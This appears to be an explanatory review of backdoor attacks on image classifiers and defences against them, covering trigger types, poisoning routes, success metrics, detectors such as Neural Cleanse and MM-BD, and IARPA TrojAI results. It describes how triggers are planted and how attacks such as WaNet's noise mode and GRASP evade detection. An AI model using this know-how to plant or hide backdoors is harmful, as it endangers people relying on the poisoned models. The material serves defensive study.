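# Choosing a backdoor mitigation from the detected properties of the trigger

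## What is a backdoor, and which properties can its trigger have?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, the network returns the attacker's chosen output, called the target class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first demonstrations to 2017. Most research since then has dealt with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A defender who suspects a backdoor can cut parts out of the network, train it further, screen its inputs or throw it away. Many of the tools for doing this assume that the trigger has certain properties, such as being small or looking the same in every picture, so a defender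 needs to know what kinds of trigger exist before choosing among them.

In the usual example of a backdoor, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) altered the training data of a network that finds US traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. They copied some training images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of the stop sign in each copy, and relabelled the copies "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit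 sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who tests such a network on ordinary photographs will probably accept it. Accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, a larger loss than the average shows, but a buyer with no backdoor-free network for comparison cannot know that the attack caused it. The attack left a clearer trace inside the network, where Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a later layer that became active only when a trigger was in the picture.

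Someone deliberately trains a backdoor into a network, which distinguishes it from two other faults that look much the same from outside. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a network that nobody tampered with, and a badly trained network may misread a whole class of images without any attacker's help. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that both faults complicated detection throughout TrojAI, the backdoor research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

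### How the backdoor gets in

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two routes of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker can only insert altered images into the training set, and someone else trains the network in good faith. The attacker may need very few images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a face recognition system that assumes no knowledge of the network or its training data. After 57 poisoned images were added to a training set of hundreds of thousands, the network identified more than 90% of faces with a particular pair of purple sunglasses as the target person.

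In outsourced training, the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the finished network. This threat is realistic because many developers start from other people's models. In an industry survey that Dunnett and colleagues cite, 48.1% of participants used third-party weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Control over training also allows more elaborate attacks, such as training a second network solely to generate triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who skip training and edit the weights of a finished model, in some cases by flipping a single bit in memory.

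Poisoned images can carry false or correct labels. In the traffic-sign attack the labels are false, and anyone who looks through the training data may notice stop signs labeled "speed limit". A clean-label attack avoids this by keeping the labels correct. The attacker would put the yellow square on correctly labeled speed limit signs and hope that the network learns to treat the square itself as evidence of a speed limit sign. Guo and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by whether the attacker can set the labels. In a clean-label attack, the legitimate trainer assigns them.

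### The properties of a trigger

A backdoored network $f$ returns the correct label $y$ for a clean image $x$, so $f(x)=y$. If the attacker's procedure $B$ inserts the trigger into the image, the network returns the target class $t$, so $f(B(x))=t$. The properties of a trigger are properties of $B$. Dunnett and colleagues sort attacks by how much of the image $B$ changes (local or global), whether the trigger stays the same from image to image (static or dynamic), and what $B$ does to the pixels.

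The yellow square is local and static, and it replaces pixels. With a mask $m$ that equals 1 under the sticker and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $p$,

$$B(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The literature calls this attack BadNets, after the paper.

The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues is also static but covers the whole image. It mixes a second picture $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the original:

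$$B(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training images, which a human might review, and a larger one when attacking, since success rises with $\alpha$. With 115 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. But an attacker can't blend a cartoon into every pixel that a security camera records, so the same researchers turned to glasses. These are a semantic trigger, an object or attribute that could plausibly belong in the scene. "Semantic" refers to what the trigger means to a person and implies little about its pixels. In the digital version of the experiment, the glasses overwrite part of the face, as the sticker overwrites part of the sign.

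A static trigger is one pattern that works on every image, so a defender can search for it. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, instead trained a generator network together with the classifier to give each image its own trigger. They trained the classifier on clean images with their correct labels, images carrying their own trigger with the target label, and images carrying another image's trigger with the correct label. A further penalty stopped the generator from producing the same pattern for every image. A defender who copies the pattern from one triggered image onto others will therefore usually fail to activate the backdoor. On a set of German traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 99.84% of images, but the network still gave the correct class 96.80% of the time when an image carried another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs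 in ten classes, that second figure was lower, at 88.16%, so some triggers did work on other images.

A trigger can be a slight warp of the image instead of an added pattern. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image using a field $M$, which specifies where in the original image each point of the new image gets its colour. *WaNet* builds $M$ from random shifts on a coarse 4 × 4 grid, smoothed over the whole image. In a human inspection test, the warped images had a fooling rate of 38.6%, compared with less than 9% for the triggered images of each of four earlier attacks.

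The training process mattered here as much as the trigger. When Nguyen and Tran poisoned the data in the ordinary way, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping. Neural Cleanse, which detects backdoors by trigger inversion (searching for an input change that forces a given output), then detected the backdoor. They next added a "noise mode", in which about a tenth of the training images got the true warp and the target label, while about a fifth got a randomly disturbed warp and kept the correct label. The network now had to learn the exact warp, and Neural Cleanse no longer detected the backdoor.

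WaNet also shows that "dynamic" is a loose term. Dunnett and colleagues class WaNet as dynamic because the change in pixel values differs from image to image. But the attacker applies the same field $M$ to every image, so a defender could in principle recover it. In the input-aware attack, the only fixed thing to recover is the generator itself.

A colour filter can also be called either fixed or input-dependent, because the filter stays the same but its effect on each pixel depends on the picture. TrojAI used what Reese and colleagues call Instagram triggers, which shift the colours of the entire picture, for instance to a sepia tone. Methods that search for a compact patch fail on these triggers because there is no such patch to find.

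| Attack | Trigger | Coverage | Same on every image? | Effect on pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Sticker or small patch | Local | Yes (static) | Replaces them |
| Blended | Faint overlaid picture | Global | Yes (static) | Adds to them |
| Input-aware | Patch from a generator | Mostly local | No (dynamic) | Replaces them |
| WaNet | Slight warp | Global | Same warp, different pixel changes (usually classed as dynamic) | Moves them |
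| Instagram filter | Colour shift | Global | Same filter, different pixel changes | Recolours them |

A trigger can also be limited to images of certain classes. The attacker may want the sticker to affect only stop signs, or every sign. To build triggers that work on one source class, the TrojAI team put the same patch on images of other classes during training and left those labels correct, so that the network learned the combination of patch and class. Reese and colleagues call a trigger that works on all classes "global", regardless of how much of the image it covers. Some of the TrojAI triggers worked only at a certain position in the image or only in a certain colour. Most attacks make the network assign all triggered images to a single target class, but in a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues trained a network to read each triggered digit as the next one up.

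### What the defender holds

A defender with the weights can inspect and change the network, but one with only query access, such as a customer of an online classification service, can only send images and read the answers, and so has to work on the inputs. *BDFirewall* (2025) is designed for the second case and tries to clean each image before it reaches the model.

Besides the model itself, defenders most often have a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. Dunnett and colleagues compared mitigation methods assuming that the defender has the weights and 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, but no triggered images. Two images per class is 86 images for the German traffic-sign set, which has 43 classes. With the original training data, a defender could search for the poisoned images directly, but third parties seldom supply that data with a model. Captured inputs that carry the real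 trigger would help most, but Reese and colleagues doubt that defenders can count on having them, since attackers do not usually disclose their triggers.

With some of this in hand, the defender has four possible responses:

- Prune: remove or silence the neurons or weights that the backdoor depends on.
- Retrain: continue training, usually on clean images, until the trigger no longer leads to the target class.
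- Filter inputs: reject suspicious inputs, or clean them, before they reach the model.
- Discard the model: replace it with one from a source the defender trusts.

### Measuring an attack and its mitigation

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{clean images with } f(x)=y}{\text{all clean images}}.$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that end up in the target class:

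$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered images with } f(B(x))=t}{\text{all triggered images with } y \neq t}.$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. Guo and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues apply it, but the formula that Abbasi and colleagues give does not. Without the condition, a model whose backdoor has been completely removed would still have an ASR of about 10% on ten equally common classes, because it classifies images of the target class correctly. If a trigger works only on stop signs, the ASR should be measured only on stop signs.

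Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their correct label back after mitigation:

$$\text{recovery accuracy} = \frac{\text{triggered images with } f(B(x))=y}{\text{all triggered images}}.$$

A low ASR does not guarantee a high recovery accuracy. If the repaired network classifies the stop sign with the sticker as a warning sign, the attack has failed, but the car still may not stop. Papers report recovery accuracy under several names. *BDFirewall* calls it "poisoned sample accuracy". *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) divides it by the clean accuracy before mitigation, which makes results on easy and hard datasets easier to compare.

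A trigger can confuse a model that has no backdoor, so even a clean model may not have an ASR of exactly 0% or a recovery accuracy of exactly 100%. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the yellow square cut the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) accounts for this by running the same triggered images through a matching clean model and comparing the two models' ASRs.

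TrojAI combined two of these quantities into a single score, Fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{clean accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{clean accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

Suppose that mitigation brings the ASR of the traffic-sign network down from 95% to 5%, and that clean accuracy slips from 92% to 88%. Then

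$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{95-5}{95} \times \frac{88}{92} \approx 0.947 \times 0.957 \approx 0.91.$$

Quite different outcomes can produce a score of 0.91. A method that removed the backdoor completely but reduced clean accuracy to about 83% would also get this score. The formula does not include recovery accuracy.

A model that never had a backdoor has no attack to reduce, so Reese and colleagues set the ASR term to 1. If the same mitigation lowers such a model's accuracy by the same four points, its Fidelity is $1 \times 88/92 \approx 0.96$. This is higher than the backdoored network's score, even though the mitigation only harmed the clean model, which would have scored 1 if left alone.

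## How can a defender detect a backdoor in a trained model?

A defender who knew that a model was clean could leave it alone and lose no accuracy. Ordinary test images can't show that a model is clean, and the defender doesn't have the trigger, so the defender has to look for traces of a backdoor in the finished model. IARPA's *TrojAI* page says the programme's goal is to develop software that finds backdoors in AI systems before anyone deploys them.

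The TrojAI research teams mostly used two families of detection methods, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to a possible trigger pattern. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights and needs no inputs. Both test the model as a whole, whereas input detection checks each input for a trigger once the model is in use.

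### Trigger inversion

A patch would have to cover much of the image to make a clean traffic-sign network classify every sign as a speed limit sign, but a patch the size of a sticky note is enough in the network with the yellow-square backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign all images to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

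The search reuses the formula for the sticker, with the mask $m$ and the pattern $p$ now unknown. Given $N$ clean images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a suspected target class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(x_i \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the network gives class $t$ a high probability, so the first term is low for patches that work on many images. The second term is low for small patches, since $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of all the mask values. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too low, the patch may grow until it paints a speed limit sign over the picture, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the patch no longer works.

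The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The search starts from a random mask and pattern, computes how a slight change in each of their values would affect the total, moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. This requires that each mask entry can take any value between 0 and 1 during the search.

The defender doesn't know the target class, and so runs the search once for every class. Suppose that a network with ten classes gives these mask sizes (the numbers are invented):

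| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 61 | 74 | 58 | 69 | 12 | 66 | 80 | 63 | 71 | 55 |
| Distance from median | 3.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 52.5 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The median mask size is 64.5, and the median of the ten distances from it is 6.5. Multiplying 6.5 by 1.4826 gives 9.64, which puts it on the scale of a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by 9.64. For class 4 the index is $52.5 / 9.64 \approx 5.4$. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so class 4 is the suspected target. Class 6 has the next highest index, 1.6, and its mask is larger than the median.

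The test uses medians because a single extreme value barely changes them. If it used the mean and standard deviation instead, the tiny mask for class 4 would inflate the standard deviation, and the class would score only about 2.7.

If the search correctly detects a backdoor, it also returns the suspected target class and a recovered trigger. But the test works only when just one class, or at most a few, has an unusually small mask. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) note in *DeBackdoor* that it fails when the attacker gives every class its own target, as in the attack that made a network read each digit as the next one up. Many masks are then small, so none is an outlier. A trigger that covers the whole image may not produce a small mask either.

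Running a separate search for every class is also slow. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Neural Cleanse took about five minutes on a CIFAR-10 network with ten classes and about three hours on a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If the trigger works on only one source class, the defender may have to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

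K-Arm, a method from the Purdue team in TrojAI, shortens the search by dividing effort unevenly among classes. It runs a few steps on one class at a time, usually selecting one whose mask is already small or shrinking fast. The selection is partly random, so any class can be picked again. In one TrojAI model that Reese and colleagues describe, the true target class had a larger mask than many other classes until the fifth round of the search, so a method that dropped classes for slow early progress would have missed it. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another inversion method, ABS, and was slightly more accurate.

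Gradient-based trigger inversion can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because a roughly similar pattern also works in many backdoored models. The model's output changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, which gives the search a broad slope to follow. An attacker can remove that slope with GRASP, also from TrojAI research, by training the model so that its output changes sharply when the trigger is slightly wrong. The backdoor still works, but the search tends to miss it.

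### Weight analysis

Training a backdoor into a network changes its weights, and weight analysis tries to recognise the change directly. For each layer, or for each channel within a layer, the defender computes a list of summary numbers:

- simple statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness of the weights;
- norms, which measure the overall size of the weights;
- singular values, which show how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

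Some teams also measured how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. The defender then gives all these numbers to an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, which labels the whole model clean or backdoored.

The summary numbers should not depend on the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so a detector that compared weights position by position would give different results for two networks that behave identically. Means, norms and singular values stay the same after such a swap. Another TrojAI method sorts the weights before comparing them.

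A single statistic is hard to interpret on its own. If the largest singular value of some layer is 14, a defender can't tell whether that is high, because the normal value depends on the architecture, the data and the details of training. A classifier trained on a reference set of clean and backdoored models can learn which differences come from backdoors and which also occur between clean models. Training all those models can be slow. For META, a detector of this kind, Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured 32 hours of computing on CIFAR-10, nearly all of it to prepare the reference models and the classifier. After that, checking one model takes almost no time.

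A team at the University of California, San Diego found a trace of backdoors that a defender can look for without a reference set. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class, used to compute that class's score from the network's internal features. A backdoored network must assign both the target class's own images and triggered images from every other class to the target class, so that class's row collects unusually large positive weights. The defender adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. The idea is the same as looking for one small mask, but this method takes a few sums instead of a long search. Reese and colleagues add that the normal variation between rows depends on the architecture and dataset, so a reference set still helps in choosing the threshold.

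Weight analysis gets harder as models grow. A backdoor has to change some weights in a small network by a lot, but training can spread the same behaviour across a large network in many changes too small to stand out from normal variation. Spare capacity also matters, because a large network with a simple task has many weights that the task hardly needs, and a backdoor can occupy them. The TrojAI team tested this with a fixed dataset and trigger type and found that detection got worse as the models got larger. Part of the drop may come from the detector, because a larger model yields more statistics, and a classifier with more inputs needs more reference models to avoid fitting noise.

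Even when it works, weight analysis gives only the probability that a model has a backdoor, not a trigger that the defender can test on an image. One of the TrojAI teams therefore suggested screening models by their weights and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

### Detectors that assume no trigger shape

Trigger inversion with a mask and a pattern relies on an assumption about how the attacker changes the image. MM-BD avoids this assumption by measuring how a backdoor affects the network's outputs, whatever the trigger looks like.

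Before a classifier reports probabilities, it computes a raw score $g_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$. The margin of a class is the amount by which its score exceeds the highest score of any other class. For each class, MM-BD looks for the input that makes this margin as large as possible:

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)\Big].$$

The search starts from random pixels and changes them step by step to increase the margin. For each class, Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran the search from 30 random starting points and kept the largest margin. The final input doesn't have to resemble a real image, so the defender needs the model's weights but no images.

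A backdoor inflates $r_c$ for the target class because a trigger varies much less than a natural class. Birds differ in species, pose and lighting, but the yellow square is nearly the same in every poisoned image. The network overfits to the square and learns to raise the target class's score and lower all the others whenever it appears.

A simple case shows why the effect should be large. Take a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, and suppose that it classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean stop sign $x_s$ then satisfies

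$$g_s(x_s) - g_t(x_s) \geq \tau.$$

The attacker adds a trigger $v$ and trains the model to prefer the target class by the same margin:

$$g_t(x_s+v) - g_s(x_s+v) \geq \tau.$$

Adding the two lines cancels the stop sign and leaves

$$g_t(v) - g_s(v) \geq 2\tau.$$

The trigger has to cancel the margin for "stop sign" and then produce an equal margin for "speed limit", so its own contribution is at least twice the margin guaranteed for an ordinary image. Deep networks aren't linear and many triggers don't simply add to the image, so this explains the effect but doesn't prove that it will always appear.

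The last step is a test of whether the largest of the $K$ statistics, $r_{\max}$, is too large to be normal. The defender fits a probability distribution to the other $K-1$ values, with $H_0(r)$ the probability of a value below $r$, and computes

$$\text{p-value} = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The exponent corrects for selecting the largest value. Suppose there are ten classes and $r_{\max}$ lies at the 99th percentile of the fitted distribution. The p-value is $1 - 0.99^9 \approx 0.09$, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the detector reports no backdoor. At the 99.9th percentile the p-value is about 0.009, so the detector reports a backdoor and identifies the class with the largest margin as its target.

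On CIFAR-10, Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BD with six other detectors, using 30 clean networks and 30 networks for each attack. For each of the other six, they picked the threshold that gave the best results. The table shows results for MM-BD, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, an inversion method that looks for a small perturbation added to the image. A detection counts only if the method also names the right target class.

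| Share of correct verdicts | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean networks | 56.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| BadNets patch | 96.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Single changed pixel | 36.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 100% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Blended noisy patch | 33.3% | 63.3% | 100% |

The two inversion methods did best on particular triggers, while MM-BD did well on all of them. MM-BD was also faster, taking 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 network. Running several specialised detectors together can raise many false alarms. When the researchers combined PT-RED with ABS and flagged a network if either method did, the pair caught about as many backdoors as MM-BD but correctly passed only 66.7% of the clean networks.

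MM-BD depends on the backdoor being strong. It detected one of ten networks when a clean-label attack poisoned 0.4% of the training data and had an ASR of 11%, but all ten when the attacker poisoned more data and the ASR reached 94%. It also detected eight of ten input-aware backdoors and all ten WaNet backdoors, although neither attack uses a fixed pattern. An attacker who knows about MM-BD and controls the training can try to keep the target class's margin small, though Wang, Xiang and colleagues describe the optimisation this requires as complex and slow.

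DeBackdoor is for a defender with even less access, who has a single model, a few clean images and no view of the weights. Without the weights, the defender can't calculate which small change to a candidate trigger would improve it. The only option is to try a change and look at the output. ASR is a poor guide for such a search because it moves only when an image switches class. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. For each triggered image, let $\delta$ be the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. The smooth ASR is the average over the images of

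$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a\delta}},$$

where a large $a$ makes it almost the same as the real ASR. If a change to the trigger moves $\delta$ from $-0.5$ to $-0.3$, the image keeps its class and the ASR doesn't move. With $a = 10$, though, its contribution to the smooth score rises from 0.007 to 0.047, which tells the search that it is getting warmer.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and makes random changes, keeping those that raise the score. It also accepts some changes that lower the score, many at first and fewer later, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger. The detector reports a backdoor if the best trigger scores above 95%. It doesn't need to compare classes, so it also works when every class has its own target.

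DeBackdoor still makes assumptions about the trigger's shape, because the defender has to supply templates such as patches, blends, filters and warps. For WaNet, the search used the same kind of warping grid as the attack, with grid sizes taken from the attack's paper. An unknown type of warp would be harder to detect.

DeBackdoor performs very well on known trigger types. Popovic and colleagues report its results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. DeBackdoor reached 1.00 on WaNet, on blended triggers, on most patch triggers, and on LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each image. But a perfect ROC-AUC doesn't mean that a fixed threshold will work, and a defender with one model and nothing to compare it with has to rely on the threshold.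 On CIFAR-10, the LIRA models had an average score of 75.0%, against 15.8% for clean ones, so the 95% threshold would classify many of the backdoored models as clean.

TrojAI also looked for ways to judge a single model. One of the most successful was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then compare their weights with the original's, since a backdoored model differs measurably from its students. Reese and colleagues warn that detection with so little data is very hard in theory, especially against cryptographically secure backdoors.

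### How well detection worked in TrojAI

Developers usually choose which attacks to test their detector on, but in the TrojAI challenge the organizers chose them. For each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained clean and backdoored models and divided them into three sets. Teams developed their detectors on the first set. NIST withheld the other two, using the second for scoring and the third, the holdout set, to check whether teams had learned too much about the second from repeated submissions. Teams submitted finished programs, which NIST ran offline on its own machines, so nobody could inspect a test model by hand or adjust a detector partway through. Later rounds released fewer models for development, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

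NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a confident wrong answer. The teams soon learned to avoid the penalty by keeping their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion that range from 0.61 to 1.00 across 17 rounds and three groups of performers. The table gives the results for images.

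| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

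Teams that used trigger inversion on the same models got very different results. In February 2021, one team's inversion was not much better than guessing, while two others scored at least 0.90. Performance evidently depends heavily on how a team carries out the search, so a defender can't infer much about how well a product works from the fact that it uses trigger inversion.

The list also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it covers only the rounds in which inversion did acceptably well, a little more than half of the total. All the scores of 1.00 come from game-playing agents and language models rather than image recognition. The method used for the game-playing agents examined how an agent's choices responded to small changes in its input, without reconstructing a trigger.

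Results from weight analysis also varied. The team from the International Computer Science Institute scored 0.99 on two rounds of malware detectors and one round of game-playing agents, but 0.72 on a third malware round and 0.75 on object detection.

Reese and colleagues found that the better family of methods depended partly on how the models were trained. Weight analysis suited fine-tuned models, while inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models all start from the same published model and stay close to it, so a defender can subtract the original weights and study only what fine-tuning changed. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so even two clean models end up far apart, and the change due to a backdoor is easy to lose among the other differences.

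The February 2023 object detection round is an exception in the same results. Inversion scored 0.93 there and weight analysis 0.75, even though NIST built the round from published, pre-trained models. The round mixed several architectures and datasets, so there was no single original model to subtract. A defender therefore needs to know whether the exact starting model is available, and knowing that the model was fine-tuned is not enough.

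The programme's evaluators also ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the other rounds' models, to check whether the detectors had merely adapted to their own round. One team's detector for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. The Purdue group's February 2021 submissions did better on other rounds, with good results on the August 2020 models and fair results on the December models. Several early submissions scored very well on the released models but poorly on the withheld ones, the usual sign of overfitting. The evaluators found no such gap between the test set and the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not overfitted to the test set through repeated attempts.

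Later analysis showed that many detectors still worked when the architecture or source dataset changed, but were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of training epochs and the trigger's characteristics. A defender seldom knows these details for a downloaded model, so a detector's high score in one TrojAI round is weak evidence that it will work on that model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the gains on the holdout set varied.

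### False positives and natural trojans

About half the models in many TrojAI rounds had backdoors. The share is presumably much smaller among models that people download, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 1% do, then among 1,000 models the detector flags 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

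Outlier tests flag some clean networks by chance. MM-BD flagged 4 of the 30 clean CIFAR-10 networks, though its threshold should produce only one or two false alarms. Severely unbalanced training data can also cause false alarms by inflating one class's margin.

A search for triggers may also find a real weakness that nobody planted but that works like a trigger. A network trained on images that nearly always show cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such a shortcut a natural trojan. In another of their examples, a network labels aerial photographs, and its training photographs show playing fields beside schools but hardly ever on military bases. Someone who wanted to disguise a base could build a football pitch on it.

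Natural trojans reduced DeBackdoor's ROC-AUC to 0.9 when Popovic and colleagues tested it on handwritten-digit models with patch backdoors. Every time it guessed the target class wrongly, it guessed 8, because a few added strokes turn many other digits into an 8. Some of the planted patches measured 10 × 10 pixels on a 28 × 28 image, so a search that allowed patches of that size could redraw the digit. Searching for larger triggers will make more clean models appear to have a backdoor.

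Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue team, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose inversion has found a patch that turns stop signs into speed limit signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes, so that swapping their activity between a stop sign and a speed limit sign should also swap the network's predictions. It then does the same for stop signs with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the patch supplies ordinary features of a speed limit sign and is probably natural. If they differ, the patch changes the prediction through other neurons, as a planted trigger would. Adding Ex-Ray raised overall accuracy by 25% for Neural Cleanse and by 17–41% for ABS.

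Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory collected the clean models that at least half of the TrojAI teams had misjudged. In most rounds these made up 4–14% of all clean models. They had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which means training on slightly altered images to make the network more robust. In one round, half of them came from a single dataset out of eleven. The link to adversarial training seems to conflict with the view of Ex-Ray's developers that natural triggers are common in models trained without it. The two findings may be compatible, however, because a detector can misjudge a clean model for other reasons, and nobody confirmed that these models contained natural triggers.

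The same laboratory searched directly for trigger-like patches in the traffic-sign models of a later round. Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike, because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign itself, the same form as the planted triggers, were usually much weaker. Some succeeded more than 80% of the time, but only in backdoored models, and many of these reproduced the planted trigger, which almost always worked. A small patch that works on nearly every image is therefore much more likely to be a planted trigger than one that works on half of them.

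Whether an alarm about a natural trojan counts as false depends on what the defender wants to know. The alarm is misleading as evidence that a supplier tampered with the model. But Popovic and colleagues treat any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether planted or accidental, and a defender deciding whether a car can rely on the network has good reason to do the same.

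## What can be learned about the trigger once a backdoor is suspected?

After an alarm, a defender may want to know the target class, the source classes, and the trigger's location, size and type. Few methods give all of these. MM-BD identifies the target class but returns no pattern. Neural Cleanse identifies the target class and returns a mask, which gives a location and a size.

| Fact | How a defender estimates it | What the estimate depends on |
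|---|---|---|
| Target class | Look for one class with an unusually small mask, large margin or large row of weights | Only one class, or a few, is a target |
| Source classes | Search each pair of source and target classes separately | Enough time for all the searches |
| Location and size | Read them off the recovered mask | The trigger is a patch |
| Type | Search for several types in turn, or study captured inputs that carry the trigger | The right type is among those considered |

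A wrong assumption about the trigger's type can make the other estimates wrong. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) planted backdoors in eight face recognition models. Four of the triggers were photo-app filters, such as one that makes a face look older, and four were natural expressions, such as a smile. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small patch, identified the right target person in only one of the eight models, about as well as random guessing among ten people. The patterns it recovered for the true targets looked like random noise. The test was partly unfair because the filter backdoors were meant to work on only one source person, while Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that works on everyone. But Neural Cleanse also failed on three of the four expression backdoors, which were meant to work on everyone.

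### Searching for one type at a time

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao et al., 2023) measured how much a wrong guess about the trigger type lowers a scanner's accuracy. For each of five attacks, the researchers ran several scanners on 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones. The table gives each scanner's share of correct verdicts, where random guessing would score 0.5. The last column is for scanners the researchers built from captured examples of each attack.

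| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | ABS set for filters | BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all source classes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Patch, one source class | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Nashville filter | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Toaster filter | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| WaNet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Neural Cleanse did well only on the patch that works on all classes. ABS did better on the patch that works on one source class, because it searches each pair of classes. Its filter setting assumes that a filter is a single linear change to the colours. Of two Instagram filters, Nashville fits this assumption because it changes the values in one colour channel, but Toaster does not, so guessing that the trigger was a filter was not specific enough. On a WaNet model, the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered was too large for the method to distinguish from natural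 features of the target class.

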